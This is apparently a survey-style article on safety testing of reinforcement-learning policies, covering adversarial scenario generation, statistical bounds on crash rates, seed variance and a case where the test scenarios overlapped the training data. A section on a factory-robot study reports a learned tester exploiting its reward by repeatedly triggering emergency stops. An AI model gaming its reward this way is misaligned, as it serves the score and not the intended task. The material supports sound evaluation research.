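Aircraft that are 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically have a margin of 30. At 450 and 80 feet, the margin is −20, which is a violation. An optimiser can use the margin to rank near misses above comfortable flights, whereas both would score the same if the test recorded only whether a collision occurred. The choice of units matters because a variable with large values can dominate the margin.

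Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used such a margin to test a braking assistant and a cruise controller. Their search drew many combinations of starting conditions and movements for the car ahead, kept the few with the lowest margins, adjusted the sampling distribution to resemble them, and repeated the process. They made the starting gap between the cars large enough that a collision was avoidable. For instance, their formula requires a gap of 34 metres when the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the car ahead at 20. They then continued training the policies in the scenarios the search had found. In tests, these policies broke the safety rule less often than policies trained without an adversary.

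A plain falsifier may return a crash that requires an absurd coincidence. Adaptive stress testing therefore uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at each time step a learned tester adds an error to the position that the truck perceives for that vehicle. The tester's reward has three parts:

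- during the episode, the log-probability of each error under a model of sensor noise, so unlikely errors cost more
- if the truck crashes, nothing further
- if the episode ends without a crash, a large penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles

The tester therefore earns the highest reward for crashes caused by relatively plausible errors. With a smaller final penalty, Warner and colleagues found fewer crashes, but the errors that caused them were more likely.

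They also tried a diffusion model, a type of generative model, as the tester. It starts from 500 random error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, learns to generate similar ones, and repeats.

| Source of sensor errors | Episodes | Episodes with a crash | Mean log-probability in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the noise model | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
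| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% figure measures how well the tester learned to cause crashes. It does not estimate how often the truck crashes, even under the noise model. Stress testing produced crashes far more efficiently than the diffusion model, but its crashes were less varied and needed much less likely errors. This lack of variety fits a general drawback of falsification described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), its tendency to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

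Warner and colleagues chose the noise model to represent the largest errors a safety specification would allow, rather than the measured errors of a particular sensor. The errors of a sensor that meets the specification should therefore be no worse than the model's, but a crash probability calculated from the model would not predict the real truck's chance of crashing.

### Starting where one wrong move is fatal

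Another way to search is to place the policy directly in a difficult state. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for policies trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program first looks for any route to the end of the level, backing up to try a different action whenever the player dies. The states it backed up to on the successful route are boundary states. The player can still survive from each of them, but at least one available action can lead to certain death.

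The tester replays the successful route up to a boundary state, or to a point a few steps before or after it, then hands control to the policy and records how often it dies. Since the game may respond differently to the same action, the tester runs each test several times, and the search also repeats its actions. If an action's rarest outcome has a 10% probability, it takes 22 repetitions to see that outcome with 90% confidence.

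Tappler and colleagues leave out states in which death is already certain, because every policy would fail there. The successful route shows that death can be avoided from each remaining state, but the policy might never reach those states when it plays from the start. A high failure rate near boundary states shows that the policy recovers poorly, as in the experiments where one walking policy took over from another, but it does not measure how often the policy crashes in ordinary episodes.

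### A tester that exploited its own reward

Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning can also find loopholes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the collision avoidance of a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. They used PPO to train a simulated worker to walk and turn so that the robot would hit it. Collisions did not count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. They tested three starting positions and three safety settings: no laser scanner, a scanner that stopped the robot when something came within 1.25 metres, and one that stopped it at 2 metres.

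In one version of the reward, the worker earned between 0 and 1 at every time step for being near the moving robot, and between 100 and 200 for a collision. It often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this. Each step at a distance of 1 metre earned 0.37, so about 270 such steps earned as much as the mildest collision, before any discounting of later rewards. In the other version, the worker received one reward at the end, equal to the highest risk it had reached. Repeated near misses then earned nothing extra, and Huck and colleagues no longer saw this behaviour.

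The worker trained on the highest risk caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 configurations, and the one trained on accumulated risk did so in 19. Huck and colleagues count the choice among three algorithms as part of a configuration, so the 27 configurations cover only nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting.

The advantage was much smaller in the variety of collisions than in their number. Collisions were sorted into up to nine types, by features such as direction and speed. In the nine combinations tested, the worker trained on the highest risk found more types than random movement in four, the same number in four and fewer in one. A developer looking for different faults to repair would therefore have gained less than the collision counts suggest.

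### Finding one failure is cheaper than measuring the rate

Uesato and colleagues measured this difference directly by using the same learned predictor for both tasks. They tested policies that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and policies that kept a simulated humanoid standing from random starting postures. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no fall.

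Such a policy produces too few failures to train a predictor. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network on failures recorded earlier in the policy's training, when it was weaker. The network estimates the failure probability $f(c)$ from the starting context, which takes much less computation than simulating an episode. To find a failure, the tester draws many contexts and runs the one with the highest $f(c)$. To estimate the crash rate, the tester draws contexts from $q$, keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(c)}$, runs only those, and weights each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(c)}$.

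| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The search figures are medians over five policies. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The saving is far smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all failures, while a search can concentrate on the one that is easiest to find.

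Guided estimates also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never failed, so the test could not rank them. The guided estimate led to a version more than three times as reliable.

The method relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar contexts to the final one. If training introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate those contexts as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random result if it contains several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

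### Crashes that prove little

An adversary with enough freedom can always cause a crash, for instance by driving into the side of the car under test. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, measured how often the attacking vehicle left the road, one sign of implausible behaviour, in four methods that generate collisions from recorded traffic. It did so in 12%, 19% and 62% of trajectories with three earlier methods, and in 10% with their own, which starts from a plausible collision and reconstructs the attacker's path backwards in time.

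Implausible attackers may also be poor training material. On a set of risky recorded scenarios, policies collided in 38% of cases when trained with the method whose attackers left the road most often, 32% when trained only on ordinary recordings, and 22% when trained with the best version of Kim and Choi's method. The methods also differed in how varied their collisions were, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

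A plausible threat can still be impossible to avoid. The diffusion model found nine crashes for the truck, but avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck cannot do. Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner, though slowing down earlier might have prevented some of the four as well.

A common reply to this objection is to restrict the search to scenarios that some policy could survive. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) adjusted a generator of adversarial traffic to favour scenarios that a rule-based expert driver could get through. This cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the generator had not simply made the scenarios easy.

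A better driver might survive some of the scenarios in which the expert crashes. The expert also knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. A real car has to react to what it observes, so it may be unable to avoid crashing in some scenarios that the expert survives. The reference response of Zeng and colleagues doesn't use advance knowledge of other vehicles' movements.

Mei and colleagues trained driving policies in several ways and tested them in MetaDrive on 98 recorded scenarios and on adversarial versions:

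| Training scenarios | Crash rate, normal | Crash rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Unrestricted adversarial | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable adversarial | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable, chosen to match the policy's weaknesses | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Every change in training reduced both crash rates, although the improvement from switching from unrestricted to solvable scenarios was small compared with the variation between training runs. Even the best policy crashes so often in normal scenarios that random testing would find plenty of failures. The adversarial test is useful for comparing policies in difficult scenarios, but its 31.37% crash rate does not directly measure risk in ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how often situations like the generated ones occur.

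Hard scenarios taken from recordings avoid part of this problem. Kim and Choi's risky set comes from the 20% of a large driving dataset with the highest risk scores. A tester can therefore give the result on this set a weight of 20%, test the other 80% separately, and combine the two into a crash rate for the whole dataset.

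## How many test episodes does a safety claim need?

A short test can miss a rare crash, so a policy with no crashes in a test does not necessarily have a crash rate of zero. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and a tester runs $n$ independent episodes, drawing a new context from the stated distribution each time. The chance of seeing no crash is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

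$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The result is a 95% upper confidence bound, which means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the true crash rate would exceed the bound in at most 5% of the repetitions. The bound does not give a 95% probability that this policy is safe enough, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

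After 58 crash-free episodes the bound is 5.03%, and after 59 it is 4.95%, so a claim of "at most 5%" needs 59. The number grows in inverse proportion to the rate:

| Claimed crash rate, 95% confidence | Episodes if none crash | Episodes if one crashes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| At most 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

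The *SafeDreamer* car reached its destination in all ten test drives, but that result is still compatible with it failing to arrive in up to 26% of drives on that road.

Medical researchers call the approximation $3/n$ the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in medical writing to 1975 and describes how it is used to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient experienced. To use another confidence level, the tester replaces 0.05 with the accepted chance of error. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small trials. At 99% confidence, the 5% claim needs 90 crash-free episodes. *REIN* (2026) uses the same formula for language models. If none of 64 attempts at a question is correct, the model could still have a 4.6% chance of answering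 it correctly.

A rule that allows no crashes rejects many good policies. A policy with a true crash rate of 1%, a fifth of a 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a crash. To have at least a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 0.18% or lower. A longer test that allows a few crashes passes such policies more often.

### Allowing for some crashes

With $k$ crashes in $n$ episodes, the tester looks for the crash rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the value of $p$ that solves

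$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

For $k=0$, it reduces to the earlier formula. The hypothetical developer who saw 3 crashes in 1,000 episodes on the training maps can claim a crash rate of at most 0.77%, but only on those maps.

GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes a tester needs to support a limit of 5% at the lower confidence level of 90%:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
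|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy that fails in 1% of episodes needs a fairly short test to show that it is under the limit, but one that fails in 4.4% needs thousands of episodes.

Textbook intervals based on the normal distribution are unsafe here because the usual estimate of the standard error is zero after a crash-free test, so the interval shrinks to a crash rate of exactly 0%. The Wilson interval is a better approximation but can still be too optimistic. After 59 crash-free episodes, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.4%. A policy with a true crash rate of 4.5% has a 6.6% chance of passing 59 episodes without a crash, so for that policy the bound is too low more than 5% of the time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for this reason, although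 they are wider and make its shield more cautious. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method a safe default for any yes-or-no outcome. However, Clopper–Pearson requires a plain count of crashes, so it does not apply to the weighted estimates from importance sampling.

### When episodes are not independent

Suppose a policy always crashes on 5% of maps and never on the rest. A tester draws 10 maps, drives each 100 times and sees no crashes. The formula for 1,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.3%. But the repeated drives add no information, and the chance of drawing ten harmless maps is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Counting maps instead of drives gives a bound of 26%.

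Usually repeated drives on one map are only partly alike. If the tester runs $m$ episodes on each map and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes on the same map, the variance of the observed crash rate is larger than for independent episodes by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten episodes per map and a correlation of 0.1 between episodes on the same map, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1.9, so 1,000 episodes give about as much information as 526 independent ones. Drawing a new map for every episode avoids this correlation. The simulator must also start each episode with fresh random numbers. If two parallel copies share a scenario seed and the policy is deterministic, they may run the same episode twice.

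The tester should also fix the number of episodes in advance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability of a harmful output and notes that they change abruptly as samples accumulate. The upper bound falls gradually while outputs are harmless and jumps when a harmful one appears, so a tester can make the system look safer by choosing when to stop.

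GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. This weakens the guarantee unless the tester adjusts for the repeated checks. For example, a tester might accept a policy after 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with at most one, or 105 with at most two. If the policy fails in exactly 5% of episodes, each rule alone would accept it about 10% of the time, but trying all three in turn would accept it 18% of the time. The tester can restore the guarantee by dividing the permitted chance of wrongly accepting a policy among the planned checks.

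### Testing many conditions

Each additional condition brings another chance of a misleading pass. With 20 independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% across $M$ conditions by allowing each bound only a $0.05/M$ chance of being wrong. This works even if the tests are not independent.

The correction adds surprisingly few episodes per condition. If no episode ends in a crash, supporting a 5% limit on the crash rate takes 59 episodes for one condition, 102 per condition for nine, and 149 per condition for a hundred. The total still rises from 59 episodes for one condition to 14,900 for a hundred, mostly because there are more conditions to test.

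The correction is needed when the tester defines the operating domain as the conditions that passed. It is not needed when the tester makes a single claim that the policy is safe in every condition and drops that claim if any condition fails. The tester can then make a false claim only if an unsafe condition passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Choosing among policies creates the same problem. If a developer tests 20 policies that each crash in 5% of episodes, there is a 63% chance that at least one completes 59 episodes without crashing. Retesting the chosen policy on new scenarios gives a bound on its crash rate that the selection has not distorted.

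### Ten thousand episodes per condition

CORE-RL, published in October 2026, combines these methods for a buyer who receives a policy as a sealed program. The buyer can send it observations and receive actions, but cannot inspect its network, reward or training. GS and colleagues run 10,000 episodes in each condition and count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or its cost exceeds 100. A condition passes if the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound on this failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across the whole group of conditions.

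They tested policies trained with PPO, with TRPO (a related algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy), and with a Lagrangian version of each, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCar, a robot has to reach goals among hazards. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. The combined failure rates without added noise were:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
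|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | 99.1% | 80.9% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| SafetyCar | 19.5% | 13.7% | 19.7% | 4.6% |
| SafetyPointGoal | 10.6% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |

Only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. On SafetyCar, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's observed failure rate was below the limit, but the bound was 5.1%, so the policy failed. It would have passed if either kind of failure had been counted alone, since it missed the goal in 1.6% of episodes and exceeded the cost budget in 3.0%.

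Without the correction for nine conditions, the SafetyCar bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. Results this close to the limit depend partly on luck. When GS and colleagues added a small random error to the car's actions, failures fell from 460 to 444 in 10,000 and the policy passed. A difference of 16 could easily be due to chance, yet because of it the certified domain includes the car with the added error but not the car without it. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.6% would need about 37,000 episodes per condition to have a 90% chance of passing.

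### What noise did to the policies

The main noise tests covered nine conditions, combining three levels of noise in the readings the policy receives with the same three levels in the actions it sends. The levels were 0%, 5% and 10% of the range of each reading or action. With 10% Gaussian noise in both, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate on SafetyPointGoal rose from 2.9% to 68%. Noise in the readings caused almost all of this increase, raising the rate to 67% on its own, whereas noise in the actions alone left it at 3.0%.

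PPO on SafetyCar shows why a tester needs to count both kinds of failure:

| Gaussian sensor noise | Missed the goal | Exceeded the cost budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 70.1% | 14.6% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 80.7% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

If a tester recorded only safety costs, the car would look safer with a noisier sensor. So would the robot in SafetyAnt. With 5% sensor noise, PPO's task failures there rose from 16% to 86%, while its rate of exceeding the cost budget fell from 97.5% to zero, because a robot that can no longer run properly rarely exceeds a speed limit.

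GS and colleagues also tested perturbations they call adversarial, which keep errors within a fixed bound. These did far less damage than random noise. On SafetyAnt, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 3.1% of episodes with adversarial sensor errors of up to 6%, but in 91% with uniform random noise of 5%. An attacker free to choose any error within a 6% bound could reproduce the 5% random noise, so either the attack was weak or its percentages refer to smaller quantities than the noise percentages do. Passing this test should not count as evidence that a policy can withstand the worst possible errors.

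### Physics, delay and layout

The appendices contain further tests of SafetyCar. These are some of the results for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy:

| Change to the test | Failure rate | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 5.10% |
| Mass and friction both 25% lower | 5.25% | 5.78% |
| Physical parameters redrawn each episode, widest setting | 5.25% | 5.81% |
| Actions delayed by five time steps | 4.20% | 4.70% |
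| Layout changed, "mild" | 18.91% | 19.90% |
| Layout changed, "hard" | 15.80% | 16.72% |

Changing mass and friction made little difference, but the policy started so close to the limit that it passed none of the nine combinations. It did pass, at 4.3%, with moderately randomised physics, one step below the widest setting, but again this was probably by chance.

In GS and colleagues' detailed results, this policy passed all six conditions with a delay of two or five steps and failed all three with no delay, although they describe it as unreliable under delay. Its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 with the longest delay and no other noise, so the car may have met fewer hazards because it reached fewer goals. PPO's safety failures also fell with delay, from 19.5% to 12.4%.

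Changing the layout had a much larger effect. PPO's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 91% in the "mild" version and to 68% in the "hard" one. All four policies did worse in the mild version, so these labels are a poor guide to difficulty. A buyer who tested only mass, friction and delay would have missed the policies' greatest weakness apart from sensor noise.

### The limits of the certificates

Each certificate applies only to the condition tested. Passing at 5% noise and at 10% does not prove that the policy is safe at 7%, though this may be reasonable to assume if its behaviour changes smoothly. A pass with random noise also does not cover a sensor that always errs in the same direction.

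The cost budget matters as much as the noise. The Lagrangian policies were trained with an average budget of 25, but the test fails an episode only if its cost exceeds 100. On SafetyPointGoal with adversarial perturbations, the average bound across the nine conditions is 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. Both bounds are correct, so a buyer has to decide which budget represents acceptable harm.

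The reward certificates are much weaker than the failure certificates. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the smallest and largest possible total reward, $a$ and $b$, and the observed mean $\hat\mu$. With an error of $\delta$ per condition, the true mean is at least

$$\hat\mu-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyPointGoal, the mean reward was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278. The margin of 300 implies an assumed reward range of 20,000, roughly a thousand times the mean. Reducing the margin to 10 with the same range would take 9 million episodes. If the buyer could show that rewards stay within a range of 100, the margin would be only 1.5 with the existing 10,000 episodes. On SafetyAnt, where rewards are larger, the 300 margin still leaves a useful lower bound of 2,563 from a mean of 2,863.

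### Many episodes or many training seeds?

GS and colleagues trained one policy for each algorithm and task, always with seed 0. That is enough for a buyer deciding whether to accept a particular policy, but not enough to show that TRPO-Lagrangian usually produces safer policies than PPO-Lagrangian, because another seed might have reversed their ranking.

Suppose a training method produces policies with a mean crash rate $\mu$, and the rate varies between training seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a researcher trains $S$ policies and tests each for $n$ episodes, the variance of the estimated mean is

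$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{Sn}.$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. With a mean crash rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, the typical errors are:

| Training seeds | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
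| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.8 |

A thousand episodes spread over ten policies are more informative about the method than ten thousand episodes of one policy.

Some questions need only one seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, says a single run is enough for a quantity that varies little and that the researcher can measure over many prompts. It says a single run can't show that training raised accuracy by two percentage points, because accuracy varies by more than that between seeds.

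How much seeds matter depends on the task and the precision needed. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found that variation between seeds was small in its robot-navigation and manipulation experiments and did not explain the main differences it studied. Its variances correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. That is small when methods differ by tens of points, but large for a claim that a method's policies fail in at most 5% of episodes.

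### Resampling by training seed

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended a way to include this variation in a confidence interval. The researcher first reduces each training run to one score, such as its crash rate over all test episodes. A computer then draws the same number of runs at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. With several tasks, the computer resamples the runs separately within each task.

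Five policies trained with the same method might have crash rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%, each measured over 10,000 episodes, for a mean of 4%. Treating all 50,000 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 3.8% to 4.2%. Resampling the five policies gives 1.6% to 8.0%, because each resample's mean depends heavily on how often it includes the 12% policy. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats its ten training seeds as the independent units and does not count successive checkpoints of one run as separate evidence.

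Resampling cannot make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then checked what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. Confidence intervals from three runs were too narrow, while ten runs gave reliable intervals for averages over all 26 games. Ten may be too few for a crash rate on one task, because there are no other tasks to average over. Fixing the seeds in advance makes results easier to repeat, but does not show how the method would perform with other seeds.

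They also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging. This suits comparisons of reward, where one exceptional score can dominate the average, but in safety tests it can hide the most important result. In the example above, it would exclude the policy that crashes in 12% of episodes and give an average crash rate of 2.3% instead of 4%. A safety report should therefore give every policy's crash rate.

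Faster simulators have since made larger checks practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it less. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and a researcher with only those three runs could not have known this. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds, which left intervals of about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

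Tetteh and Fleming (2026) applied resampling by seed to a safety result in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. In a difficult MetaDrive setting, they compared a standard constrained method with one that also rewarded the car when an image model rated the scene as safe. They trained ten policies with each method and drove each policy for 50 episodes. The share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget, was 31.6% with the standard method and 19.4% with the added reward.

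Tetteh and Fleming's 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would have given about 7 to 17.5 points, a little over half the width. Even the wider interval leaves out error from the choice of scenarios, because they tested every policy on the same 50 scenarios and resampled only the seeds. They consider the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise, partly because two sets of policies trained with identical settings differed by 6.8 to 8.2 points.

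A developer may care less about the average policy than about how often training produces an unsafe one. The zero-crash formula applies here too if each training run counts as one trial. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a similar calculation using a two-sided interval. If none of 50 training seeds learns the task, the chance that a new seed will learn it could still be as high as 7.1%. If ten seeds all produce policies that meet a crash limit, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce a policy that exceeds it. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 training runs. A developer who retrains a policy for each release will therefore usually find it cheaper to test every new policy separately.

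## How can a test set-up give a false result?

A confidence bound on a crash rate assumes that the simulator ran the scenarios the tester intended, with the policy the tester meant to score. If either assumption is wrong, running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of the wrong crash rate. Two papers by the same researchers, from June and September 2026, show how easily this can happen. Both are about training simulated cars with help from CLIP, the image model in the earlier example of resampling by training seed. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a written phrase.

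*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also used CLIP. Images that matched phrases about safe driving earned the car extra reward, and images that matched phrases about an imminent crash were meant to raise the penalty on cost. Both methods were tested in three MetaDrive settings with increasingly dense traffic, called Easy, Medium and Hard. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. On Medium, CLIP cut catastrophes from 41% to 26% of episodes (95% interval for the reduction: 5 to 26 points). The paper described the 20 test scenarios as held out from training.

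### A fix that left the test scenarios unchanged

MetaDrive draws its scenarios from a numbered pool, and the testers asked for seeds 10000 to 10019. Tetteh and Fleming had noticed that the number they asked for was not the number they got. With a pool of $N$ scenarios, the scenario that runs is the remainder after dividing the seed by $N$:

$$\text{scenario}=\text{seed}\bmod N.$$

With the default pool of 100, the test ran scenarios 0 to 19, which were also training scenarios. The pool was enlarged to 10,000 to correct this.

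| Requested seed | Scenario with a pool of 100 | Scenario with a pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10019 | 19 | 19 |

Since 10,000 is a multiple of both pool sizes, the test ran the same scenario numbers before and after the fix. No other seeds would have helped, because a remainder after division by $N$ is always between 0 and $N-1$, and those are the numbers of the training scenarios whenever training and testing share one pool. To hold scenarios out of training, a developer could train on numbers 0 to 9,999 and give the test simulator a pool of at least 10,020 scenarios, so that seed 10019 selects scenario 10019.

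The larger pool made it less likely that a policy had trained on a particular test scenario. Training lasted a million steps and an episode at most 1,000, so each policy trained for at least 1,000 episodes. If the simulator picks scenarios evenly, a policy trained for 1,000 episodes would encounter each scenario in a pool of 100 about ten times, but would have only a 10% chance of encountering a given scenario in a pool of 10,000. Shorter episodes would raise that chance, because more of them would fit into training. Nobody recorded which scenarios the policies trained on, so the real overlap is unknown. In September, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledged that every test scenario was in the training pool and described their MetaDrive results as measuring performance on the training distribution.

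A direct check is to log the scenario numbers that the simulator actually loads in training and in testing, and look for any that appear in both. Comparing the maps themselves is safer, in case two numbers produce the same map. In June, the researchers relied on an indirect sign. Both methods had catastrophe rates of about 40% before the fix, and when CLIP was ahead afterwards, as expected, they took this as confirmation. But a fault can remain even when the expected result appears, and a team that looks for faults only after disappointing results will tend to keep mistakes that favour its method.

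### What became of the improvement

The September paper tested a different set of policies, with 50 episodes for each policy instead of 20. These are the catastrophe rates from the two papers:

| Setting | June, standard | June, with CLIP | September, standard | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

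The gain on Medium had disappeared, and the 95% interval for the change ran from a reduction of 8.8 points to an increase of 14. The reduction on Hard was new, as there had been almost no difference in June. On Easy, CLIP more than doubled catastrophes.

On Medium, the rate with CLIP barely changed between the two papers. The gap between the methods closed because the standard method's rate fell from 41% to 26%. A reader who saw only the gap might have assumed that the CLIP policies had become worse.

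Both tests used scenarios from the training pool, so overlap with training alone cannot explain the change. The tests differed in the policies, the number of episodes, and the handling of traffic and of the simulator between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming did not vary these one at a time, so nobody can tell which of them produced the June result.

Even the June set-up is uncertain. The June paper reported rates of 41% and 26% for the pool of 10,000 and no difference between the methods for the pool of 100, but the September paper gave the same two rates for the pool of 100. The figures for Hard also differ, since the June paper reported 33% and 31%, from five policies per method, while the September paper gave the earlier result as 28.3% and 26.7%, from three. If the test program saves the pool size, software version and scenario numbers with every result, nobody has to reconstruct them later.

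The September results also overturned the June paper's explanation of why CLIP should help. The June paper plotted one drive in a racing simulator in which CLIP's danger score rose several steps before a collision. In September, the researchers checked 360 episodes of the same task and found that none of CLIP's scores rose before contact. The danger score also had almost no influence on training, because its term in the penalty update never exceeded 0.005, while the median difference between cost and budget in the same update was 15.2. Advance warning through the penalty therefore did not help, though CLIP's extra reward for safe-looking images may still have helped on Hard.

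### Resets, seeds and repeated training

MetaDrive redraws the traffic every time an episode starts, whatever the scenario number, so two policies tested on "scenario 7" can meet different cars. This does not bias either crash rate, because the traffic is still a random draw. It does waste information when a tester wants to compare the policies. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the two policies' outcomes in single episodes, and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes on the same scenario. With $n$ scenarios, the variance of the estimated difference is

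$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

If the two standard deviations are equal and $\rho$ is 0.5, running both policies in identical scenarios halves the variance, so the tester needs half as many episodes. Random traffic lowers $\rho$, which makes this reduction smaller.

For the September tests, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic, which made episodes repeatable but left only one traffic pattern on each map. A tester can get both variety and repeatability by giving the traffic its own recorded seed and testing with several seeds.

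They also found that a simulator reused for several episodes kept some of its internal state, so the result of one episode could depend on the episodes before it. They switched to creating a new simulator for every episode. When they repeated five episodes this way, each gave exactly the same reward, cost and length as before.

Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator they used, does not produce the same starting state each time it is given the same seed. The June paper listed seeds 10000 to 10019 as held-out tests there, but the episodes were random draws. Random draws are fine for estimating a crash rate, but the tester can't compare policies from the same starting states, so more episodes are needed. In June, catastrophes fell from 7.5% to 5.0% over 120 episodes per method. In September, with 1,200 episodes per method, they fell only from 13.2% to 12.7%.

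A tester can detect these faults with a few short runs, using a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation:

| Comparison | Correct result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed in two new simulators | Identical episodes | The simulator ignores the seed or redraws traffic |
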